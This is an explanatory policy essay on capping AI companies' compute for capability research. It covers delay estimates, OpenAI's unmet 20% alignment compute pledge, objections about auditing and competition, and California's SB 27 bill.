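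That last result holds only if customers give up a modest share of their service, so it weakens the case for a cap less than it seems to. As customers lose more chips, each further chip is worth more to them. If they had to give up 34.5% of their service instead of 11.5%, taking the chips from capability research would lose less value, however many chips customers could use later.

Both the 75% starting risk and the productivity of safety research are assumptions. Gan set the productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If the risk starts at 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%. Gan notes in the paper on risk ceilings that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If the reduction is very small, the chips moved to safety research would be wasted.

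### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to align superintelligence with what people intend, over four years. It set up a team for this under Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

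The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not what it bought later. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. If it had secured roughly that many by the time of the pledge, 20% was about 21,000, or 1.2% of the fleet it was using two years later. Contracts for chips that had not yet arrived could make the true figure larger. OpenAI published no breakdown of its compute, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was keeping the promise. Regular audited figures would at least have let them see the shortfall while the team still existed.

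### Objections

Capability research is hard to tell apart from other work. Dean and Larsen say their basic method wouldn't be robust enough once companies had a strong reason to understate their research, but extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reports using 15% for capability research might be using 21%. By Gan's formula, the cap would then delay the end of the takeoff period by 5.2 months instead of 7.4. An imperfect audit could therefore preserve most of the effect.

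Under their strict definition, safety work that also makes models stronger counts towards the cap, so a company might drop useful safety projects to make room for training runs. A looser definition would protect those projects but make the cap easier to exceed. Lifland responds to doubts about auditing by arguing that almost every other way of slowing AI needs the same checks, because any rule is easy to break on chips that nobody monitors.

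A cap might also partly offset its own effect, because a company that moves chips from research to customers earns more and can spend the money on more chips. Suppose this made its fleet 20% larger throughout the takeoff period. Fifteen percent of the larger fleet equals 18% of the original one, so the company would finish about five weeks sooner than the formula implies, a small loss out of 7.4 months. Gan leaves this effect out on the grounds that companies sign most of their contracts for compute years in advance.

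But selling 2.7 times as much compute, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would push prices down, and investors betting on a company's future lead might invest less if it had to hold back on capability research. If the company's compute then grew more slowly for years, the delay could be much longer, as the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies.

A company that limits its research while its rivals don't gives up much of its chance of leading and reduces the overall danger only a little. Dean and Larsen hope that audited figures would make it easier for companies to limit their research together, since each could see whether the others were doing so. A law would be more reliable, but an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

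According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. A company that kept 15% of its compute in research would still be making progress, and Gan's formula puts its loss at 7.4 months, well within that year. Parrack also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because it has nine times as much compute. The weak point in this argument is the estimate of the lead. If China is less than six months behind, or pools its chips, a 15% cap leaves less room than calculated here.

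Amodei agrees that AI should advance more slowly but calls stopping or pausing it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland reports that Amodei favours blocking models that become dangerously capable without matching improvements in safety and security. Under that approach, a company could use as much compute for research as it liked until one of its models was blocked. Regulators would also need to be able to judge how dangerous a model is, whereas a cap would only require them to measure compute.

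The most direct effect of a cap would be to delay useful progress. If a stronger AI would have found a treatment for a disease, patients would wait months longer for it. Meanwhile, customers would have far more compute for running existing AI. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers' share of compute rises from 19% to 51%, which by Gan's square-root rule makes their service worth 64% more at first. A model 2.7 times as good would have given them the same gain, and Gan assumes that models become ten times as good over the takeoff period, so customers would be better off early and worse off later. Scientists might benefit from a cap if today's AI can solve their problems, but they would be worse off if they need a stronger model.

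### A cap in law

California may be the first place to try moving compute away from capability research on purpose. On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would, from April 1, 2027, cap the share of compute that the largest developers can use for frontier AI research. It would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on such research over the previous 12 months and had trained at least one very large model. These companies would also have to wait before using new models for research. From July, a state agency could set a minimum amount of compute for safety.

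The bill leaves both the cap's percentage and the length of the waiting period blank. By Gan's formula, a 40% cap would delay a company that now uses half of its compute for research by only about 1.3 months, so the bill's effect depends almost entirely on the percentage legislators choose.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. They think it could gain a year or so if things go very well, but worry that the limits will be too weak and come too late. They also want legislators to remove or revise an exemption for smaller models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses the bill, but writes that he would not have a year earlier because he would have feared that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

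Congress could still block it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on developing AI models for three years. Nobody has formally introduced the draft yet.

Even if SB 27 passes unchanged, it wouldn't require independent checks of companies' compute figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. If the AI Futures Project's forecasters are right, AI will have taken over AI research about a year before the first of those checks.
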